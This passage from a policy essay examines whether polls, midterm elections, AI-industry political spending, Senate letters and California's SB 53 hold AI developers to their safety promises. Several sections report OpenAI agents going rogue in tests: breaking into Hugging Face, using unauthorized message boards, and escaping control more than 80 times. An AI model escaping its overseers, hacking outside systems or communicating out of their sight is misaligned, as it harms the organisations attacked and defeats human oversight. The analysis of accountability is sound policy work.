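Freeder and colleagues also averaged questions, to test whether bad questions explained the unstable opinions. Going from one question to four raised the correlation by about 0.18. Even with averaging, the gap between people who knew none of the candidates' or parties' positions and those who knew all four was 0.48. Bad questions should confuse both groups, yet the people who knew the positions gave consistent answers. This is good evidence that many opinions really were unstable. It doesn't show that learning a candidate's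 position makes a voter's opinion firmer, since people with firm opinions may be more likely to look the candidates up.

Their British results suggest that politicians are partly responsible for how much voters know. In the mid-1990s, 40% or more of British respondents could place the parties correctly on all four economic issues. Between 1997 and 2001, when the parties had moved closer together, only 24% could. If American parties do not take clearly different positions on AI safety, many voters will have trouble learning which one is stricter.

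Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what people would do about an issue. Nicholas Haas and Rebecca Norton asked people for their views on ten issues, then had them divide $1.50 between two opposing interest groups on each. In the Niskanen Center's *How Citizens Match Their Issue Positions to Candidates and Causes* (2018), Haas says that the ordinary survey questions did well overall. The two methods gave similar results on abortion and guns, where the parties have long been opposed. Most Democrats and most Republicans said they favoured equal pay, but they were much further apart when they gave money. On newer issues, people may agree with a pleasant-sounding goal without being willing to support the laws it would require.

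### Voters who care about one issue

Most voters may not need to know much about candidates' positions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse suggested that particular issues might matter mainly to small groups, which he called issue publics. A hunter, for example, might follow every vote on guns and ignore other issues. If enough people followed AI policy this closely, they could hurt a politician's chances of election over a lax position that everyone else had missed.

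How well voters know where candidates stand depends on whether they learn more about the issues they care about. *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?* (Robison) used a survey that followed Americans through the 2008 campaign. Respondents rated how important each of ten issues was to them personally, in most cases in January. Between June and November, interviewers asked them four times where Barack Obama and John McCain stood.

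People who considered an issue important were no more likely to know the candidates' positions on it. Robison ran 38 tests, covering individual issues at different stages of the campaign, and found a statistically significant relationship in only two. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two. People who came to care more about an issue during the campaign did not learn more about it either, and a survey from the 1970s gave the same result.

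The evidence is mixed. Robison cites research in which members of groups with an obvious stake in an issue paid more attention to it and learned more. Other studies found that people remember candidates' statements better on issues they care about. Robison also suspects that the usual survey question is too crude to identify the people who follow an issue closely, because most people call most issues important.

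Issue publics may well exist, but a high importance rating in a poll is a bad way to find them. Salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote, can rise sharply without voters learning what the candidates would do, and the pandemic is an extreme example. An issue public for AI safety would probably be a small group of people who already read about the companies, and their votes alone would rarely decide an election.

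### Parties, endorsements and voter guides

Voters can sometimes tell where a candidate stands without studying the candidate. If Republicans usually oppose a policy, a voter who sees "Republican" on the ballot can reasonably guess that the candidate opposes it too. This is the main argument that democracy can work even with poorly informed voters, and it is strong on issues that clearly divide the parties.

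Party labels can mislead voters when a politician disagrees with the party. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* used a 2006 survey to test whether Americans knew how their senators had voted on seven prominent bills. People interested in politics were the most likely to be right when a senator had voted with the party and the most likely to be wrong when the senator had voted against it. They knew enough to guess from the party but didn't know about the exception. These voters might therefore not notice if a senator broke with a party that favoured strict rules for AI companies.

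Party labels are also useless in a primary election, where the candidates all belong to the same party. *What Do the Voters Know?*, written by Reuning and Winter for the progressive polling group Data for Progress, reports a mid-2019 survey of 509 likely voters in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. It asked them which candidates supported each of six policies. In aggregate, respondents were mostly right, especially about simple and familiar ideas such as free college. On other policies, many guessed from a candidate's general reputation. For example, they tended to think the left-wing candidates Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren wanted to abolish the immigration enforcement agency ICE, although both had said they would reform it.

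Endorsements from interest groups could fill this gap, since a group that follows an issue closely can tell voters which candidates are on its side. But voters have to know what the group wants. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2024), in *Heuristic Projection*, give the example of a voter who favours redistribution and learns that her representative has a perfect rating from Americans for Prosperity, an economically conservative group. She should like the representative less, but if she has never heard of the group, she may take the rating as praise.

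In a student thesis, *Conservationism is not Conservatism*, Kaufman found that most interest groups' endorsements did not help people work out how their representatives had voted. In a follow-up study, people did not know the groups' positions. The thesis also cites Arthur Lupia's contrary finding that voters could learn from endorsements and advertisements. Both findings can be right, because people can learn much more from the endorsement of a famous gun-rights group than from that of a group with a bland name. Few groups that campaign on AI are likely to be as well known as the National Rifle Association, and their names may not show whether they want stricter or looser rules.

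Fuller information seems to work better. Cheryl Boudreau and two colleagues ran an experiment in a local San Francisco election where almost every candidate was a Democrat. Some voters received the party's endorsement, some a non-partisan guide to the candidates' policies, and some a diagram placing them and the candidates on a left-right scale. All three helped people who knew little about local politics choose a candidate with views like their own. When the party's endorsement conflicted with the more detailed information, many voters followed the details (Niskanen Center).

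Boudreau calls voter ignorance "a solvable problem", and her experiment gives some support for that. But her team gave people the information directly, and she says that getting voters to use it is still an open question. She also does not think the results apply to a contest between a Democrat and a Republican. They are most relevant to primaries and city elections, where a clear guide to candidates' positions on AI could help voters who already have a view on the issue.

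### Voting on results

Voters can also judge a government by what happens, regardless of its promises and positions. Someone who loses a job in a recession can vote against the president without knowing anything about economic policy. Guntermann and Lenz cite earlier evidence that American voters responded to deaths in the Iraq War and to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Their own survey cannot rule out this kind of punishment. Among people who had lost a friend or relative to the virus, views on virus policy had almost no connection with support for Trump. But if some of them blamed him for the death and turned against him, whatever they thought about masks, this would not show up as a link between their policy views and their votes.

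Voters who judge politicians by results may act too late to prevent harm from AI. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, voters have no bad outcome to punish. If the model later helps someone cause a disaster, voters may remove the politicians who allowed it, but only after people have been hurt. A politician who expects this may be careful in advance, even if no voter currently knows their position. That works only if the politician thinks a disaster is likely enough and expects to be in office when it happens.

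Voters would also have to know which party controlled each chamber of Congress. In a July 2012 Pew Research Center survey, only 40% of registered voters knew that Republicans had a majority in the House but not in the Senate. If Congress failed to regulate AI companies and a disaster followed, many people might blame the wrong party.

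## Do public opinion and political attention reach AI developers?

By the autumn of 2026, most American voters were worried about AI and wanted the government to control it more strictly. Because of that worry, some Republicans probably lost votes and dozens of communities voted against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models. It has had much less visible effect on whether developers keep their safety promises. For public worry to hold developers to those promises, voters would have to care enough about AI to base their votes on it, politicians would have to respond, and the response would have to hurt a developer more than keeping the promise would.

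### What the polls asked

In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, and 57% said the administration did not take the risks seriously enough. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), a September survey of registered voters, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. When Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* asked 1,074 likely voters that month to choose between two views, 64% said the government needs to regulate AI, while 26% said it should stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Support for regulation was three points higher than in March, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In an NBC exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters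 thought AI would do society more harm than good.

Several pollsters asked different questions and got similar results, so the general picture is probably right. But "guardrails" could mean anything from age limits on chatbots to a ban on larger models, so people who want them may want very different laws.

All these questions are about AI in general or how the government handles it, not whether a developer did what it had promised. Respondents could answer every one without being able to name an AI company. A June poll by AIPI (2026), an advocacy group, came closer with a question about testing models before release, which developers have promised to do. AIPI first told respondents that the government had been working with major AI companies to let its experts run such tests, and listed the dangers the tests would cover. Pollsters have to explain a subject that few people follow, but answers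 given after an explanation don't show how many people would notice if a developer skipped a test.

### Important to many voters, decisive for few

Polls differ on how much AI mattered in the midterm elections of 3 November, mainly because they asked about it in different ways. An NBC News exit poll, reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), asked how much data centres had affected people's votes. Other polls asked people to name or rank their priorities. Two of these appear in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) by the Cato Institute, a think tank wary of regulation. Another comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm whose founder spoke at a Newsweek event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

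| What the poll measured | Result | Pollster | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important issue in people's vote for Congress | Under 1% named AI and data centres | New York Times/Siena, October | Cato Institute |
| How voters ranked 11 issues | AI and data centres came 10th, ahead of climate change | Gallup | Cato Institute |
| What drove people's votes | AI came last, at 1% | Cygnal, after the election | Mills |
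| How much data centres mattered in people's vote for Congress | 23% said "crucial" and 33% said they were a major factor | NBC News exit poll | Nazzaro and Frazin |

These results are compatible, because voters can call every issue major when a poll asks about one issue at a time. Someone who cared a lot about data centres and even more about the price of petrol would be among the 56% in the last row, but not among the 1% in Cygnal's poll.

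A politician has more to fear from the second kind of voter, who would change sides over AI, but there seem to be few of them. In the exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they predominantly voted for Republican candidates. Still, a small group can decide a close race, because the gap between two candidates changes by two points if 1% of voters switch from one to the other.

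### Which party, and which candidate

In Quinnipiac's September poll, voters thought Democrats would handle AI better than Republicans, by 42% to 29%. Rasmussen Reports also found a significant Democratic advantage. But Democrats led on all seven issues Quinnipiac asked about, and by 12 points when it asked which party should win the House, so their 13-point lead on AI may reflect little more than their general popularity at the time.

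On AI, 16% of voters gave no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues. Another 13% said there was no difference between the parties on AI.

These answers do not show how many voters knew what the parties or candidates proposed, because which party would do a better job is a matter of judgement, with no wrong answer. To measure that knowledge, a survey would have to ask, for example, which of two Senate candidates wanted mandatory AI tests before release. Few Americans could identify the presidential candidates' positions on masks in 2020, so there is little reason to expect high scores on a newer and more technical subject.

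Even voters who paid attention had trouble telling where some candidates stood on AI. Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed comprehensive federal regulation, but several Republican candidates disagreed with him, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). In Michigan's Senate race, the Republican Mike Rogers wanted to slow AI development so the government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, replied that Rogers would put Trump's wishes first. Voters therefore had to decide whether to judge Rogers by his own statements or by Trump's position.

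In Texas, the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton presented himself as a champion of regulating big technology companies, citing his lawsuits against social media companies and his calls to limit how AI bots interact with children. But by mid-September he had taken no position on the safety risks from the major AI developers, and his campaign did not answer specific questions about federal regulation. A voter could easily have assumed from his record on social media that he would also be tough on AI developers.

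### What voters decided

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, El-Sayed won his race, and James Talarico beat Paxton. Campaigners on several sides quickly credited AI for these results, but the evidence is mixed.

In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), survey researchers report on interviews with 1,000 American adults in August. Among those who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centres was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences.

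This is consistent with data centres having moved votes, but it does not show whether voters' views on data centres or their political preferences came first. Trump defended data centres loudly all year, so some people may have turned against them because they already disliked him. CBS News (2026) instead attributes the Republican losses to the same economic issues that helped Trump win in 2024. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a much larger Democratic advantage on data centres, 21 points among voters in battleground areas. But Climate Power, the campaign group that publicized this poll, wants politicians to believe that opposing data centres wins elections.

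Local ballot measures are much clearer evidence of what people wanted, because voters could decide on data centres directly without needing to know where any candidate stood. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other developments.

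These contests were spread unevenly across the country. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the Newsweek event, said that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly.

Little of this opposition was about the safety of AI models. When the August survey asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the same event that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing" happening with AI.

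Restrictions on data centres do hurt developers, who need enormous amounts of computing power and may have to build it more slowly or farther away. But a local ban hurts a developer that keeps its safety promises as much as one that breaks them, so it gives neither a reason to be safer.

### A promise about permits

Texas governor Greg Abbott made a promise about data centres that proved easier to enforce than most AI safety commitments. In 2025 he had predicted that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as the backlash grew in 2026, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found that Texas was still issuing some, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system, according to Nazzaro and Frazin.

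The promise was specific, outsiders could check it, and Abbott was about to face an election. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, repeatedly attacked him over it, calling it a pause "in name only". She won, but Democrats did so well that year that nobody can say how much the permits contributed.

Chief executives of AI companies are not elected, and an advocacy group cannot count the safety tests that a company failed to run. Abbott's defeat could also discourage other politicians from changing their minds, because a politician who adopts a popular position late may still lose to an opponent who held it first.

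### Money from AI companies and their leaders

Politicians also had to consider how AI money might affect them. Two large funding networks, each tied to a leading developer, spent money on the midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation and receives part of its money from Anthropic.

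| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The figures from NDTV Profit probably overstate Leading the Future's success, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who were likely to win anyway. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looks instead at competitive races. In the twelve called by the next morning, the side that cryptocurrency and AI groups supported lost nine. These results don't show whether voters favour AI regulation either, because more than $64 million of the money was cryptocurrency spending on one Senate race in Ohio, and some of the AI groups in White's count favour stricter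 rules.

Leading the Future's most striking defeat was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, but she lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Her opponent's technology proposals included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI developers.

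The fight over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI regulation law, probably mattered more to the industry. He lost a Democratic congressional primary in June. Public First had spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so money alone cannot explain his defeat. Other legislators could still conclude that writing an AI law would bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

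Brockman, OpenAI's president, had already given Leading the Future $25 million that year and planned to give the same again. After Bores lost the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew the second donation. This is the clearest example from the midterms of outside politics changing what a developer's leader did, although it changed a political donation rather than a safety practice. The pressure came from staff, not voters. Like the dispute over OpenAI's exit contracts, this suggests that leaders have more to fear from their own employees than from most other audiences.

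AI money became more of a liability as the election approached. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that the AI groups were changing their tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. Miller and colleagues report that Leading the Future and Public First largely avoided directly supporting candidates in general elections. Leading the Future also had a tactical reason to prefer primaries, where it thought money did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

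Candidates did not always adopt their donors' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida. He then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails to ensure that AI develops "carefully and transparently".

But opponents of regulation need fewer allies in Congress than its supporters do. A federal law has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and survive a possible presidential veto. Leading the Future can therefore lose most competitive races and still have enough allies to block or weaken a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded reporters of the 60-vote requirement after the election.

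In February, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. It then helped, through Public First, to elect candidates who want stricter rules for the whole industry. These actions can be consistent, because a law, unlike a voluntary promise, would also bind Anthropic's competitors. But members of Congress who owe part of their success to Anthropic's money may be reluctant to criticize the company when it breaks a promise. Whether that happens will become clear only after they take office.

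### What senators got from OpenAI

Politicians can also pressure a developer by demanding information. On 9 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI's Sam Altman a letter about the Hugging Face attack. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide records of its policies and of how it had handled agents that went rogue (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*).

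Senator Hawley's most useful questions were about what METR's outside investigation left out. METR's report disclosed a lot about the agents, but METR examined mainly one week of activity and did not review OpenAI's own investigation. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, well before that week. Hawley also complained that the investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it. A senator who obtained those details would have learned more than METR could publish.

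Hawley also accused OpenAI of letting its tests continue after it knew that the agents were misbehaving. If true, this would be the most serious fact in the episode, because it would mean that OpenAI chose to take the risk and did not simply fail to contain the agents. METR's assessment did not establish when OpenAI found out, so Hawley's accusation went beyond that evidence. Politicians gain attention from accusations whether or not they are right, and the theory of reputation suggests that careless accusations weaken a developer's reason to behave well.

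The next day, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded to both senators. He called the attack an important moment for AI safety and said the company had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report (Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press article). That report had come out two weeks earlier. The statement, as the Associated Press quoted it, contained no apology, new document or new commitment.

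Altman made his pledge on embedded evaluators after Anthropic had made its own that same day, which explains the timing better than the senators' letters do. The letters could still have influenced him, since his pledge came three days after Hawley's letter and a company facing questions from both parties has a good reason to look open. But OpenAI's pilot did not meet Van Hollen's request, because it gave access to private organizations and not to federal agencies.

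### What the new Congress could do

A company can easily answer a senator's letter with a press statement, but a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, is much harder to avoid. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027, and some have promised to use their subpoena power. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests" to supply the paper for all the subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar, chair of the House Progressive Caucus, wants protection from "AI billionaires" to be a top priority.

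Their past record is a reason for caution. In 2024, a bipartisan group of senators recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little to follow up. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online has stalled repeatedly, though hardly any politician would say they oppose its goal. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a far more ambitious bill that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It would need support from many Republicans, and Trump would probably veto it.

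Investigations need far fewer votes than laws. A committee could demand a developer's safety test records and compare them with the developer's system cards, which would help check the promises that reporters find hardest to verify. Developers might also keep better records if they expected such a demand.

Committees have limited time, and their members gain more from investigating a famous scandal than from making a routine check. Senator Hawley wrote to OpenAI about an attack that the victim had disclosed almost two months earlier and that newspapers had covered all summer. If a developer quietly skips a test and nothing goes wrong, no senator has an obvious reason to ask for the records.

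## What does the law add to reputational pressure?

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. Companies still choose what to promise, but the state can now penalize them for breaking those promises.

### What SB 53 requires

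The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models the company uses only internally.

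SB 53 defines a catastrophe much more broadly than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

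When one of these companies releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. If this rule had existed in March 2025, Google would have had trouble justifying the three weeks Gemini 2.5 Pro was public without a model card. Google called the release experimental, and SB 53 exempts releases meant mainly for developing or evaluating the model, but that is a weak excuse when anyone can use the model.

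| What a large developer does | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Skips a test that its framework promises | Violation |
| Removes the test from its framework first | Lawful, if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| Describes the test so vaguely that nobody can tell whether it took place | Probably lawful |
| Claims to have run a test that it skipped | Violation, unless the claim was reasonable and in good faith |
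| Releases a new model without the required report | Violation |

Developers can therefore still get out of a promise by revising it. If a pause commitment were part of a company's legal framework, the company could withdraw it as long as it published its reasons. The 30-day limit also seems to let a developer weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version, and tell the public afterwards. Still, critics who have both versions and a written justification can scrutinize a change more easily than critics who have to spot an altered footnote.

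The ban on false statements may be more useful to reporters, because much of what they know about testing and security comes from the developers themselves. A developer can leave out information to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could check it later.

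### What employees and the public can learn

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. The company may not punish them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. A large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) says a whistleblower must get monthly updates on the company's investigation. Steptoe, another law firm, says employees can sue over retaliation themselves.

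None of these protected channels leads to a journalist or an outside evaluator, so this part of the law would not obviously help an employee OpenAI dismissed for talking to METR. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The public may never hear what the state learns. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. But *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) exempts incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymized, combined information about the incidents. Customers cannot leave a company over an incident if they don't know which company was involved.

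Even the Hugging Face attack might not have met the definition of a critical safety incident. Most of the categories require death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that category covers agents that broke out of a test of their hacking ability.

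### The missing risk tiers

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Outside critics must either persuade him to act or publicize the violation themselves. In February 2026 and again in September, The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

The February dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project thought OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards, which OpenAI had not applied when it released the model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had explained that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The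 Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The September allegation is simpler. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the new rules. The framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in four categories and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier has its own safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

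OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document described how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and published the results, including its rating of Astra at the Critical level for cyber abilities.

That reply is somewhat persuasive for cyber risk, since a reader who knows that Astra is Critical may learn little from an extra number. It is much less persuasive for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated that danger at Hugging Face.

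OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. It would then have kept its promise to assess the models, but SB 53 also requires the public report to summarize the results of assessments made under the framework. OpenAI would still have to show that its published Preparedness results met that requirement. The Midas Project seems to have the better argument, though no court has ruled on it.

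Anyone can check for a missing tier without a leak or access to the company. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that OpenAI wrote these rules itself. In February he called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little (Fortune). Since the start of 2026, a critic who says OpenAI broke its word can add that it may also have broken the law. That accusation is more newsworthy and harder for the company to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

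### What California did next

California did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September, then subpoenaed the company for information about cyber incidents involving OpenAI and its models (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco.

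The suit mainly claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53, and news reports about the case do not mention the missing tiers.

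The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If the court agrees, developers will have to expect that a state can use their ordinary safety assurances against them, even those that appear in no legal framework.

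OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it. The first point may be fair, since Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its controls.

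The investigation has already produced an admission from OpenAI that it lost control of agents in its tests more than 80 times, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. Reporters had not been able to establish that number. But the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so even an official with legal powers may struggle to get the details.

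These cases suggest that enforcement of the law depends partly on publicity. The missing tiers were easy to prove but obscure, and California has taken no visible action over them. The Hugging Face attack was harder to fit under SB 53, but it had been in the news for months, and the state sued under older laws. Two cases are not much evidence, and the attack was also far more serious than a gap in a document, which could explain why the state sued.

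Attorney General Bonta has reasons to choose his cases carefully. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but an official in his position might hesitate to sue over a violation few voters have heard of.

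### Thirteen minutes of sales

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million each time a developer breaks the law, depending on how serious the violation is. The California Legislature lowered that maximum from $10 million while considering the bill. A company with an annual revenue run rate of $40 billion makes $1 million in sales about every 13 minutes and $10 million in a little over two hours.

If each of OpenAI's three releases counted as one violation, the company could owe at most $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, it could owe at most $12 million for twelve violations, which is less than three hours of sales.

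A fine this small cannot enforce an expensive promise by itself. At the same run rate, the company sells about $770 million a week. If delaying a model for a week lost it 1% of that week's sales, the delay would cost $7.7 million, more than seven times the maximum fine for a single violation. According to Fortune, OpenAI has said that tighter security for its training and testing caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

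The fine should be large enough to enforce a promise that is easy to keep, such as publishing four numbers with each model, so it is a little puzzling that OpenAI didn't publish them. It may have thought the tiers duplicated its other results. Or publishing a tier may be more burdensome than it looks, because a high one would commit OpenAI to particular safeguards.

California's lawsuit could cost OpenAI much more. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it found one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, each defendant would owe $250 million. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. Such changes could affect OpenAI's conduct more than the payments, because they could apply directly to the testing.

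SB 53 may do more by improving the information that critics have, which does not require a large fine. In the media model, raising the chance that a report is right (*q*) from 70% to 90% cuts the share of users who must follow accurate reporting from about 63% to 31%. Required reports, a ban on false statements and safer channels for employees could all improve critics' information, though the confidentiality of incident reports works against this.

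An official finding would help too, as inspectors' findings did in Johnson's study of workplace safety. The Midas Project can publicize a missing tier, but OpenAI can answer that it complies, and most readers will not compare the documents. A court ruling would settle the matter for them.

How much a ruling would hurt the company depends on what it did wrong. When companies published false financial accounts, the reaction from investors cost them far more than the legal penalties, but companies that polluted lost little beyond the penalties themselves. A finding that OpenAI had lied to customers about its security would be more like the false accounts, because customers would wonder what else was untrue. A finding that it had omitted a loss-of-control tier might bring only a modest fine and brief bad press.

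### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, one day before California announced its subpoena of OpenAI, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles" that would voluntarily hold the companies to robust internal controls. The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

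The accord therefore relies on reputation, as the 2023 White House commitments did. Trump could criticize a signatory or deny it government business, but the accord doesn't oblige him to, and he has opposed slowing AI development. He also signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. If that effort succeeded, companies could replace a legal duty backed by a small fine with a promise that carries no fine.

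A voluntary pledge can still create legal risk, because a regulator may be able to treat a developer's false claim to follow it as deceptive. This gives critics one reason to want developers to make their promises in public, even when nobody can enforce the pledge itself.

### Other regulators

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has long considered a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A false promise about the security of customers' files easily meets that standard, but one about biological-weapons tests is a harder case because the company could argue that few people chose its chatbot for that reason. The FTC's power is therefore probably weakest for the promises that customers also do least to enforce.

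The FTC is conducting an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls it the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents, and says attorneys general from 15 states are also seeking information from OpenAI. Because the FTC is investigating several companies at once, it can compare their conduct, which would test OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out.

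Other states have concentrated on harm to users. At least eight had sued OpenAI by November, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and gave adults dangerous advice, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida filed first, in June, under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The risk of having to pay personally gives a chief executive a reason for caution that a company fine does not.

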